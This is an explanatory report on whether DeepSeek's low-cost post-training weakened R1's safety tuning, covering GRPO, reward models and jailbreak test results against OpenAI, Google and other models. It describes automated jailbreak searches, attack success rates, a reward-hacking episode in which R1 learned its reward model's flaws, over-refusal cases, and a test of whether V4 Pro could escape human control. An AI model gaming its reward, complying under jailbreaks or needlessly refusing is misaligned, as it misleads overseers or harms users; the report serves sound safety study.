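# Cheap reinforcement learning and AI safety: did DeepSeek trade safety for performance?

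## What is safety tuning, and how could saving money weaken it?

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training in which developers teach it to decline harmful requests or handle them safely, while still answering ordinary ones. It happens after the model has acquired most of its knowledge, and it needs its own data, scoring and tests, all of which cost money. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems at mathematics and programming for a reported fraction of the cost. By the end of the month, testers had easily got R1 to comply with harmful requests. Many observers linked this weakness to the model's low cost. Whether they were right depends on how a model learns to refuse requests.

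### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions. If a user types in a question, the model may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

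Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, says that post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, so labour is an obvious place to save money. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used this sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with people writing the example answers and then ranking the model's attempts. The sequence became the standard method.

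The score can come from a fixed check or from a second model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the key, or run a set of tests on a piece of code. DeepSeek calls this kind of check a rule-based reward. No fixed check can decide whether a reply about toxic chemicals goes into too much detail, so developers train a reward model, a second model that only scores answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other, and the safety model learned from single answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks, because over a long run of RL the model being trained tends to find answers that score well without being good.

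### What the model learns to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives examples of an early version of GPT-4 being both too permissive and too cautious. When asked how to create a bomb, the early version began to list some general steps, while a later version declined and offered help with something else. The early version also declined to explain where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that cigarettes are harmful, although OpenAI lists that question among those its model should answer.

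Safety tuning works on both mistakes at once. During SFT the developer pairs the bomb question with a short refusal and the cigarette question with a helpful reply. During RL the model generates several replies to each, and the scoring favours the refusal in one case and the answer in the other. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used about 6,700 conversations for this step at OpenAI. They deliberately mixed in requests that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a harmful text, which is a different thing from a request to write one. They also asked for different kinds of refusal. A request for criminal advice might call for a brief apology and nothing more, while someone asking about methods of self-harm should get a reply that acknowledges their distress and still withholds the method. (The "rules" in their title are descriptions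 of good and bad replies, which a language model checks. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards are simpler.)

If the borderline examples are missing or badly chosen, the model also refuses harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions for detecting this, traced it to oversensitivity to certain words. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful".

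Even a well-placed line between answering and refusing is a crude instrument, because many requests are dual-use: a student and a criminal might ask the same thing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from o3, one of OpenAI's own models. It performed a set of pyrotechnic calculations in full when the request had one wording and flatly refused the same calculations when it had another. Their remedy was to score the reply and stop trying to classify the request. Each reply *i* receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

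*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

A reply that gives dangerous detail has *s* = 0, so it scores 0 however helpful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" is fully safe, but if its helpfulness is, say, 0.1, it scores only 0.1. For a dual-use question, the best available score goes to a reply that stays general or a refusal that directs the user to something useful. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) sets out much the same goal of full help for benign requests, limited help for dual-use ones and refusal for malicious ones. It also found that some models look safe on average but behave inconsistently when the same task is requested for a different purpose.

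Teaching this kind of graded judgement probably takes more careful examples than teaching a list of forbidden subjects. Mu and colleagues describe human safety data as costly and slow to collect, and quick to go out of date when policies change. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred replies to self-harm requests that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. Fixing such mistakes means paying for new labels. A developer in a hurry could buy fewer labels, write vaguer instructions or leave old mistakes in place, and the model's refusals would get worse.

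Cheap safety tuning can still be good. The same team used a language model for most of the judging and labelled only 518 replies by hand. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a version trained on human feedback. A small budget is a reason to look at what the developer did, but it doesn't show that the safety tuning was weak.

### Attacks, filters and open weights

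Most of the alarming numbers about R1 come from tests that use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when attacked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates are often harder to interpret than they look, because two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The rate depends on the choice of harmful requests, the attacker's resources, the model's settings, and the person or program that decides what counts as success.

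A model's measured attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt is independent and works one time in ten. An attacker with ten attempts will get through at least once about 65 per cent of the time, so the same model could be listed at 10 per cent in one table and 65 per cent in another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. No leading model is immune to attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

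Comparisons can also mislead when one test covers a model alone and another covers a whole system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. That software may include an external filter, which checks requests or answers and can block them. Filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against misuse. A tester who uses a company's app may therefore be measuring the model and its filter together. Two models with identical training could then show very different attack success rates, high for the one tested alone and low for the one tested with a filter.

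The bare model matters especially for R1 because DeepSeek released it with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The download does not include DeepSeek's filters. The model's own refusals remain, but a user can train them away, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. Bengio and colleagues note that many modified open-weight models with disabled safeguards already exist. The original developer also cannot stop someone from misusing a copy on their own machine by closing their account.

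### How R1 tied cost to safety

R1 is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, judged its abilities comparable to those of o1, then OpenAI's leading public reasoning model. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent. The shock was largely about R1's low cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the underlying model at about $6 million, while rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads.

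On 31 January 2025 researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 against 50 harmful requests drawn at random from a public collection. The attack success rate was 100 per cent. The researchers wrote that DeepSeek's cost-efficient methods, including RL, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Fortune (2025) reported the findings within two days. The technology site ITPro cautioned, as much of the coverage did not, that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's training techniques to its poor result.

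In one of the better objections, a reader commented under Cisco's post that "compromised" suggests DeepSeek's method had damaged the model's safety, when the company may have put little effort into making it safe in the first place. Those are different accusations, and a third is mixed in with them.

### Three claims in one

**The omission claim is that cheap pipelines leave out safety work.** Because this claim is about what a developer did, the evidence has to come from the developer's records of which training stages it ran, how many safety examples it used, how much labour and computing went into them, and what it tested before release. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) made a small comparison of this sort for four families of open-weight models. Meta had documented two stages of safety tuning for Llama, and the developers of Qwen had included safety among the aims of one stage. Google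 reported no separate safety stage for Gemma but had considered safety when choosing data. The study found no mention of safety tuning for Mistral and concluded that there had been none. That conclusion is risky because AI companies leave a great deal out of their technical reports. An experiment that added the missing work to the same cheap pipeline and checked whether the model started to refuse harmful requests would give stronger evidence. If a developer had done the usual safety work and its model still failed, that would be evidence against the omission claim.

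**Reasoning training erodes refusals that a model has already learned.** This does not depend on how careful the developer is. The right way to test for it is to give one model the same harmful requests before and after reasoning training, and change nothing else. Comparing R1 with o1 cannot do this, because the two differ in their base models, data and safety tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came much closer in *Safety Tax*. They put 1,000 harmful questions to an ordinary chat model and to several reasoning models that other groups had made from it.

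R1 does not clearly support the claim that reasoning training erodes safety tuning. Guo and colleagues built it from V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, rather than from V3, DeepSeek's finished chat model, and they trained it for harmlessness near the end. R1 is therefore closer to a second model built on the same base than to a modified V3, and a difference between the two does not show that reasoning training removed anything. The link to cost is also weaker here, because if reasoning training does erode refusals, it should do so in expensive models as much as in cheap ones, and money would matter mainly for restoring the refusals afterward.

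**Capability cost: safety tuning makes a model less able.** This claim runs in the other direction, from safety to performance, and it needs a different measurement. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives it a definition. Let *J*(θ₀) be a model's score on reasoning tasks before safety tuning and *J*(θ) its score afterwards. The change is then

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀)

and a negative Δ means that safety tuning has cost the model some of its reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues ran this test as well, by tuning their reasoning models for safety and repeating the mathematics and science questions. A loss under one method could still reflect clumsy tuning, so the claim needs support from several methods, and preferably from models as large as the ones companies sell. Evidence for erosion will not do as a substitute. The literature review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning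 Models* (2026) credits the two effects to different experiments.

The charge that DeepSeek traded safety for performance depends on safety tuning making a model less capable. If it doesn't, a company that skips it saves some time and money but doesn't raise its model's score on a math test. If it does, DeepSeek had a motive to skip it, but that alone doesn't show that the company acted on that motive.

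## Where did DeepSeek save money, and how much was spent on safety?

The claim that DeepSeek omitted safety work depends on which training stages it ran and what it put into them. R1's training is fairly well documented. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al.) describes the pipeline, and its supplement gives the data counts and computing costs. DeepSeek did do safety work near the end of the pipeline. It kept that work short, and the reason it gives has little to do with money.

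### R1-Zero and the four stages of R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to V3-Base, without SFT, on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, although DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions to imitate. But its output was hard to read, it mixed Chinese with English in its chains of thought, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and tidy formatting, so nothing in its RL discouraged harmful replies.

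R1 was the attempt to turn this into a usable product, and its training had four stages. The first, which DeepSeek calls a cold start, was a small round of SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and a filter kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its output. DeepSeek concedes that the conversational first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

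DeepSeek then ran RL on mathematics, code, science and logic, with rule-based rewards. It added one other reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. So the company was willing to give up a little performance for another goal, at least when users would notice the difference.

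The third stage is a much larger round of SFT. DeepSeek had the model from the second stage attempt a large set of reasoning problems several times each and kept the correct attempts, which gave it about 600,000 samples. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, some of them from V3's own SFT data. It then trained V3-Base on the whole set, so R1 learned from the outputs of the earlier stages but did not start from their weights.

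About three-quarters of the 804,745 samples are mathematics and code, and 22 per cent are "general". Refusals aren't listed as a category. The samples taken from V3 may include some, but this is unclear from the published description. The gap matters because SFT is where a model normally sees its first examples of a good refusal. The same samples were also used to train R1's smaller distilled models, which did not go through the fourth stage.

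DeepSeek introduced harmlessness training in that fourth stage, a second run of RL lasting 1,700 steps (a step is one update of the weights). It kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. For the last 400 steps, it added general prompts and scored the replies with its helpfulness and safety reward models. Over the whole stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge replies to everyday requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on the mathematics competition rose from 78.1 to 79.8. Preference training evidently didn't seriously damage R1's reasoning, but this is a poor test of whether safety tuning reduces capability, because DeepSeek was training reasoning at the same time.

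### How GRPO works

Both RL stages used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm designed to need less memory and computation than the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers. DeepSeek used 16. Each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

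*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

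If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the question from that group. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computation.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. If a model complies with a harmful request in all 16 attempts, GRPO can't teach it to refuse, because the group contains no refusal to reinforce. If one attempt is a refusal, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, against −0.26 for each of the others, and the model can learn quickly. Good refusal examples in SFT make that first refusal much more likely, so it matters whether R1's 800,000 samples included any.

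A reward model can also return finer scores than 0 and 1, which makes exact ties rare. But dividing by the standard deviation can then magnify small differences. Scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.99 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so differences that may be only noise in the reward model get the same weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

The advantages feed into the quantity that training tries to maximise:

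*J*(θ) = E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢ *A*ᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ) − β *D*ᵢ ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, and E for an average over questions and the answers sampled for them. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. Raising the probability of a good answer increases *J*, and so does lowering the probability of a bad one. The "min" and "clip" remove any further credit once a good answer has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, or a bad one less than 1 − ε times as likely, which stops one batch from changing the model too much. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1. That is a very loose limit: a good answer has to become eleven times as likely before it applies, and for bad answers it never applies, because a ratio of probabilities can't fall below −9.

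The last term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model:

*D*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − log *x*ᵢ − 1

where *x*ᵢ is the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the updated model's. *D*ᵢ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and β sets how much it counts. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could travel a long way from where it started. An anchor this loose would probably do little to protect refusals learned earlier, which matters to anyone who applies the recipe to a finished chat model.

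### What GRPO saves compared with PPO

PPO uses the same kind of clipping but calculates advantages differently. It trains an additional network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computation. Its predictions are also hard to make when chains of thought are long, because the main model may write half a solution, find a mistake and start again. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

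DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantages are mainly that it costs less to run and needs less tuning. DeepSeek also wanted R1's answers to grow longer, which PPO can discourage because it usually applies its penalty for drift at every token.

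This saving is unlikely to have made R1 unsafe, because GRPO removes only the value model, which predicts scores. It keeps the reward model, which assigns them. If a developer gives harmful replies low scores, GRPO will train the model to avoid them, just as it trains the model to avoid wrong answers to math problems.

### Cheaper judges

DeepSeek also saved a lot by judging answers to reasoning problems with fixed checks instead of a reward model. It did this partly because of cost. Guo and colleagues note that retraining a reward model takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline.

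| Type of prompt | Number | How DeepSeek scored the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Science and technology | 22,000 | Correct multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| General | 66,000 | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |

DeepSeek chose problems to suit this system. It left out mathematical proofs, for example, because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct. (The text of the supplement also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems alongside the 17,000 in code.)

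The general prompts have no answer key, so DeepSeek had to build models to score the replies. To train the one for helpfulness, it used DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of replies to the same request. V3 compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled because a reply's position tends to affect how language models rate it. The team kept 66,000 pairs in which V3 rated one reply clearly higher, and made sure that the higher-rated replies weren't simply the longer ones. Paying people to make the same comparisons would have cost far more.

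The safety reward model had a larger dataset of 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response and a label. The labels followed written guidelines, but the paper doesn't identify who or what applied them. This reward model scores the whole response, including the chain of thought, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final summary. That was sensible, since a reasoning model can include dangerous details in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer.

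DeepSeek combined the two judges more crudely than OpenAI later did. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the reply receives only the corresponding score. A flat refusal of a safety prompt can therefore earn full marks, and a reply to a helpfulness prompt loses nothing for unsafe content. OpenAI's method of multiplying the two scores fixes both problems. DeepSeek's version probably works well enough for plainly harmful requests, but it gives the model little practice with dual-use questions.

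### Twelve thousand prompts and four hundred steps

The RL data includes 12,000 harmlessness prompts. The supplement doesn't make clear whether these are part of the 66,000 general prompts or additional to them, but they make up about 8 per cent of all RL prompts either way. The number isn't negligible, since it is nearly twice what Mu and colleagues used in their experiments at OpenAI. Those were research runs, though, so they are weak evidence of what goes into OpenAI's products.

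R1 may have trained on only a small share of the 12,000 safety prompts, because the reward models ran only for the last 400 steps. Each step in the earlier RL stage used 32 questions. If the later stage kept that figure, as it kept most settings, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions of every kind. Only about 1,050 of them would have been safety prompts if DeepSeek sampled prompts in proportion to their numbers. The actual mixture is unknown, and DeepSeek may have favoured safety prompts at the end, but R1 could have trained on all 12,000 only if they made up almost all of the questions in those steps.

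DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because of reward hacking, which happens when a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the main model's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The main model had learned the reward model's flaws within several hundred steps of training. Guo and colleagues conclude that more steps with preference rewards may lead to more reward hacking. They say that for tasks without a reliable signal, they relied on human-annotated examples and ran RL for only hundreds of steps.

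DeepSeek kept preference training, which included harmlessness training, short because coding scores fell. This is the closest example in the R1 documents of trading safety for performance.

The evidence comes from the helpfulness model, though. DeepSeek reports no run in which the safety reward model caused the problem, and none in which it tried more steps with safety rewards alone. More steps might not have helped anyway, because a model can easily get a high score from a safety judge by refusing everything. A company that wanted firmer refusals could have improved the safety data, added refusals to the SFT set or retrained the reward model partway through. All of these take work, and retraining also takes computation.

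### The computing bill

DeepSeek measures R1's cost in hours of use of Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Item | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Turning V3-Base into R1 added about 5 per cent to the roughly $6 million computing cost of the base model. The $294,000 figure quoted as the price of R1 excludes the cost of the base model.

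The total also excludes the hours DeepSeek spent first trying its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. DeepSeek lists no separate cost for training the reward models, which can't have been a tiny job because they share R1's architecture, though it may have counted that training under R1. It also lists nothing for salaries, human annotators or safety testing. The figures cover only what the successful runs would have cost on rented chips, which isn't what a company pays to build and run its own cluster.

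About 8 per cent of the RL prompts were for harmlessness. If cost is proportional to the number of prompts, harmlessness RL accounted for roughly $7,000 of R1's $82,000. This estimate is only illustrative and does not come from DeepSeek. Long mathematical answers use far more computation than short refusals, and the $82,000 covers SFT as well as RL.

The cost of R1-Zero's training steps gives a similar upper limit. Its 10,400 steps cost $202,000, or about $19 each. At that price, all 400 steps with preference rewards would have cost about $7,800, including their reasoning and helpfulness prompts. Reward models make each step somewhat more expensive, but $7,000 for harmlessness alone still seems more likely to be too high than too low.

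Computing for the base model and R1 together cost just under $6 million. Harmlessness RL would have cost only about 1 per cent of that, even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. DeepSeek therefore had no serious financial reason to skimp on this computation, and if cost-cutting weakened R1's refusals, the cuts were made elsewhere.

### Labels, testers and salaries

Labour is the obvious place to look for savings. Even at seven cents a label, the safety dataset's 106,000 labels would cost about $7,400, as much as the whole estimate for harmlessness RL. Careful annotators who read long chains of thought in two languages would cost many times that, and somebody also has to write the guidelines and settle disagreements.

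DeepSeek may have avoided much of this cost. It used V3 to judge helpfulness, and if it also used a model to label safety, the safety dataset was cheap. Data labeled this way can still be good, as Mu and colleagues' results at OpenAI show. But a model passes on its blind spots to the data it labels, and people have to check the data to find them.

The main expense in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is also people's time. The supplement to the R1 paper contains a safety report that covers standard benchmarks, an in-house test set, tests in several languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek therefore spent money on testing, and it also built an external filter for its own service, but the $294,000 includes neither. The paper came out in September 2025, eight months after R1, so the tests may have been run after the release.

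Labelling, testing and staff were therefore probably the larger safety costs, but DeepSeek has published no figures for them, so we can't tell from the budget whether it omitted safety work. The record shows only that DeepSeek included a harmlessness stage, gave it a sizeable dataset and ran it briefly.

### Post-training since R1

DeepSeek has since changed its method, mostly in ways that save more labour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a preview of the company's next major model series, describes a pipeline in two parts. DeepSeek first trains separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps) and instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek then merges more than ten of these teachers into one student by a technique called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own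 answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant expert by minimising

*L*(θ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *D*(student ‖ expert *i*)

where *D* measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of expert *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to that expert. This replaces the mixed RL stage in V4's predecessor, V3.2, in which one model had to learn everything at once. DeepSeek says that it avoids the loss of performance that mixed RL often causes.

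Such a design could make safety tuning easier. A developer could train one expert to handle harmful requests for as long as necessary without changing the mathematics expert. The conflict that cut R1's preference training short would then matter less, although the student would still have to learn from both experts. Safety isn't among the report's example fields, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek did this.

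V4 also doesn't use the kind of reward model that R1 used for helpfulness and safety. For tasks with no fixed check, the model being trained grades the answers against written criteria, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations. The scores may well be more reliable, since the model can reason about an answer before grading it. But a model that fails to recognise a dangerous reply when writing it may also fail to recognise it when grading, and the report doesn't test for this.

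The post-training and evaluation sections of *DeepSeek-V4* describe no safety data or safety tests. They cover competition mathematics, office work, Chinese creative writing, and a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers on whether they would use the model for coding. R1's paper gave the size of its safety dataset and the number of harmlessness prompts, so DeepSeek has become less open about safety.

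*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the September report on a smaller model, describes the same sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation. It attributes essentially all of the improvement to better training tasks and data, which DeepSeek now produces largely by automation. Its table of contents has no section on safety. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September V4.1-Flash would also handle every request for V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, until a new Pro version was ready.

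This silence does not prove that DeepSeek had stopped working on safety. In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. Concordia designed and ran the tests, which included whether the model could escape human control. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tests found gains, but also that users can bypass the safeguards. The V4 technical report gave no sign that this spending was coming, and a table of chip hours would not have included it.

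## How do DeepSeek's models compare with OpenAI's and Google's in safety tests?

DeepSeek gave R1 some harmlessness training, but under jailbreaks R1 still gave harmful answers far more often than OpenAI's reasoning models, according to both DeepSeek's own figures and those of outsiders. The gap is smaller for plain harmful requests, and on several public tests there isn't one. R1 also looks less unusual beside GPT-4o, a non-reasoning chat model from OpenAI released in 2024. Results for Google's models have varied a lot, and at least one of them did worse than a DeepSeek model in the same test.

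### R1 under attack

R1 got its reputation from a small test that used 50 requests and cost less than $50. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 that covers cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, harassment, copyright violations and other harms. An automated program searched for a working jailbreak for each request. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Software detected the refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks.

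The program succeeded with all 50 requests against R1 and with 13 (26 per cent) against o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives rates between 36 and 96 per cent for the other four models, which were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So at least two of the requests failed against Gemini 1.5 Pro. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1, and another gave ChatGPT's rate as 86 per cent.

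Sampling error is large with only 50 requests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 16 to 40 per cent for o1-preview and about 93 to 100 per cent for R1, a gap too wide to be explained by chance. But R1 failed on only two more requests than the next-worst model, and a different random sample could easily have reversed their order, so being the only model with a 100 per cent attack success rate is less meaningful than it sounds.

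DeepSeek ran a larger test of its own. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from drugs and cybercrime to academic misconduct, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They also collected 2,232 jailbreak instructions and randomly combined them with the questions. A version of GPT-4o sorted the replies into unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers, which engage with the question and warn the user about the risks.

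| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (bare model) | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, the bare R1 gave unsafe answers about seven times as often as o1 and nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. This is probably the best evidence that R1's weakness is real, because DeepSeek has little reason to exaggerate it.

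The comparison isn't quite fair to R1, since the rivals' scores come from complete services that may include external filters. But a missing filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is also an open-weight model, and Guo and colleagues say that both it and DeepSeek's models lack such protection when people run them themselves. Its rate under jailbreaks was 29.7 per cent, close to GPT-4o's. If DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5 without a filter too, R1 was much easier to jailbreak than another unfiltered model.

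DeepSeek's rivals did better in its test than in Cisco's, probably because DeepSeek paired questions with random jailbreaks, many of which were presumably ineffective, while Cisco's program searched for one that worked. Cisco's method therefore measures how well a model resists a persistent attacker rather than typical attacks, and almost any model will do worse on that measure.

In September 2025 the US government reported a gap at least as wide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, but with no Google model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94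 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the response rates for requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses at 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

CAISI has an interest in the result. The evaluation was part of President Trump's plan for AI, and in the announcement the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9 per cent for R1 is almost as bad as CAISI's for R1-0528, so bias probably doesn't explain the result.

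A more recent ranking is kinder to R1. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist three families of jailbreak, with these results:

| Model | Adaptive attack | Second family | Third family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | 83.1 | 61.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 51.4 |

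R1 and GPT-4o score about the same here, and GPT-5 scores far higher than both. Gemini 3 does well except against the attack that adapts to the model, where it does almost as badly as R1. R1's 83.1 in one column is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's finding that R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of jailbroken questions, unless the two teams used attacks of very different quality. An average over attack families also depends on which families the testers include, so Gemini 3 would look about as weak as R1 if *aiXamine* had used only the adaptive attack.

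### Plain requests

Plain requests test whether a model recognises a harmful request at all, and R1 was much closer to its rivals on these. In DeepSeek's test, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the original questions, about three points more than GPT-4o. The gap with o1 was larger, as o1 gave unsafe answers to 9.0 per cent.

Much of o1's advantage came from refusing to answer. It refused 50.4 per cent of the questions, while R1 refused 5.6 per cent. When the models did answer, about 18 per cent of o1's replies were unsafe, compared with 27 per cent for both R1 and GPT-4o. This comparison may overstate o1's safety, because the questions it refused may have been the harder ones. Guo and colleagues prefer a safe, informative answer to a refusal. By that standard R1 did better than o1, giving safe answers to 69 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for o1.

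OpenAI's o1 probably refused some questions it should have answered, because DeepSeek's question set includes ethical subjects such as conflicts of interest at work. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 3.6 per cent of the questions and still gave safe answers to about 86 per cent, so a low refusal rate doesn't justify R1's unsafe answers.

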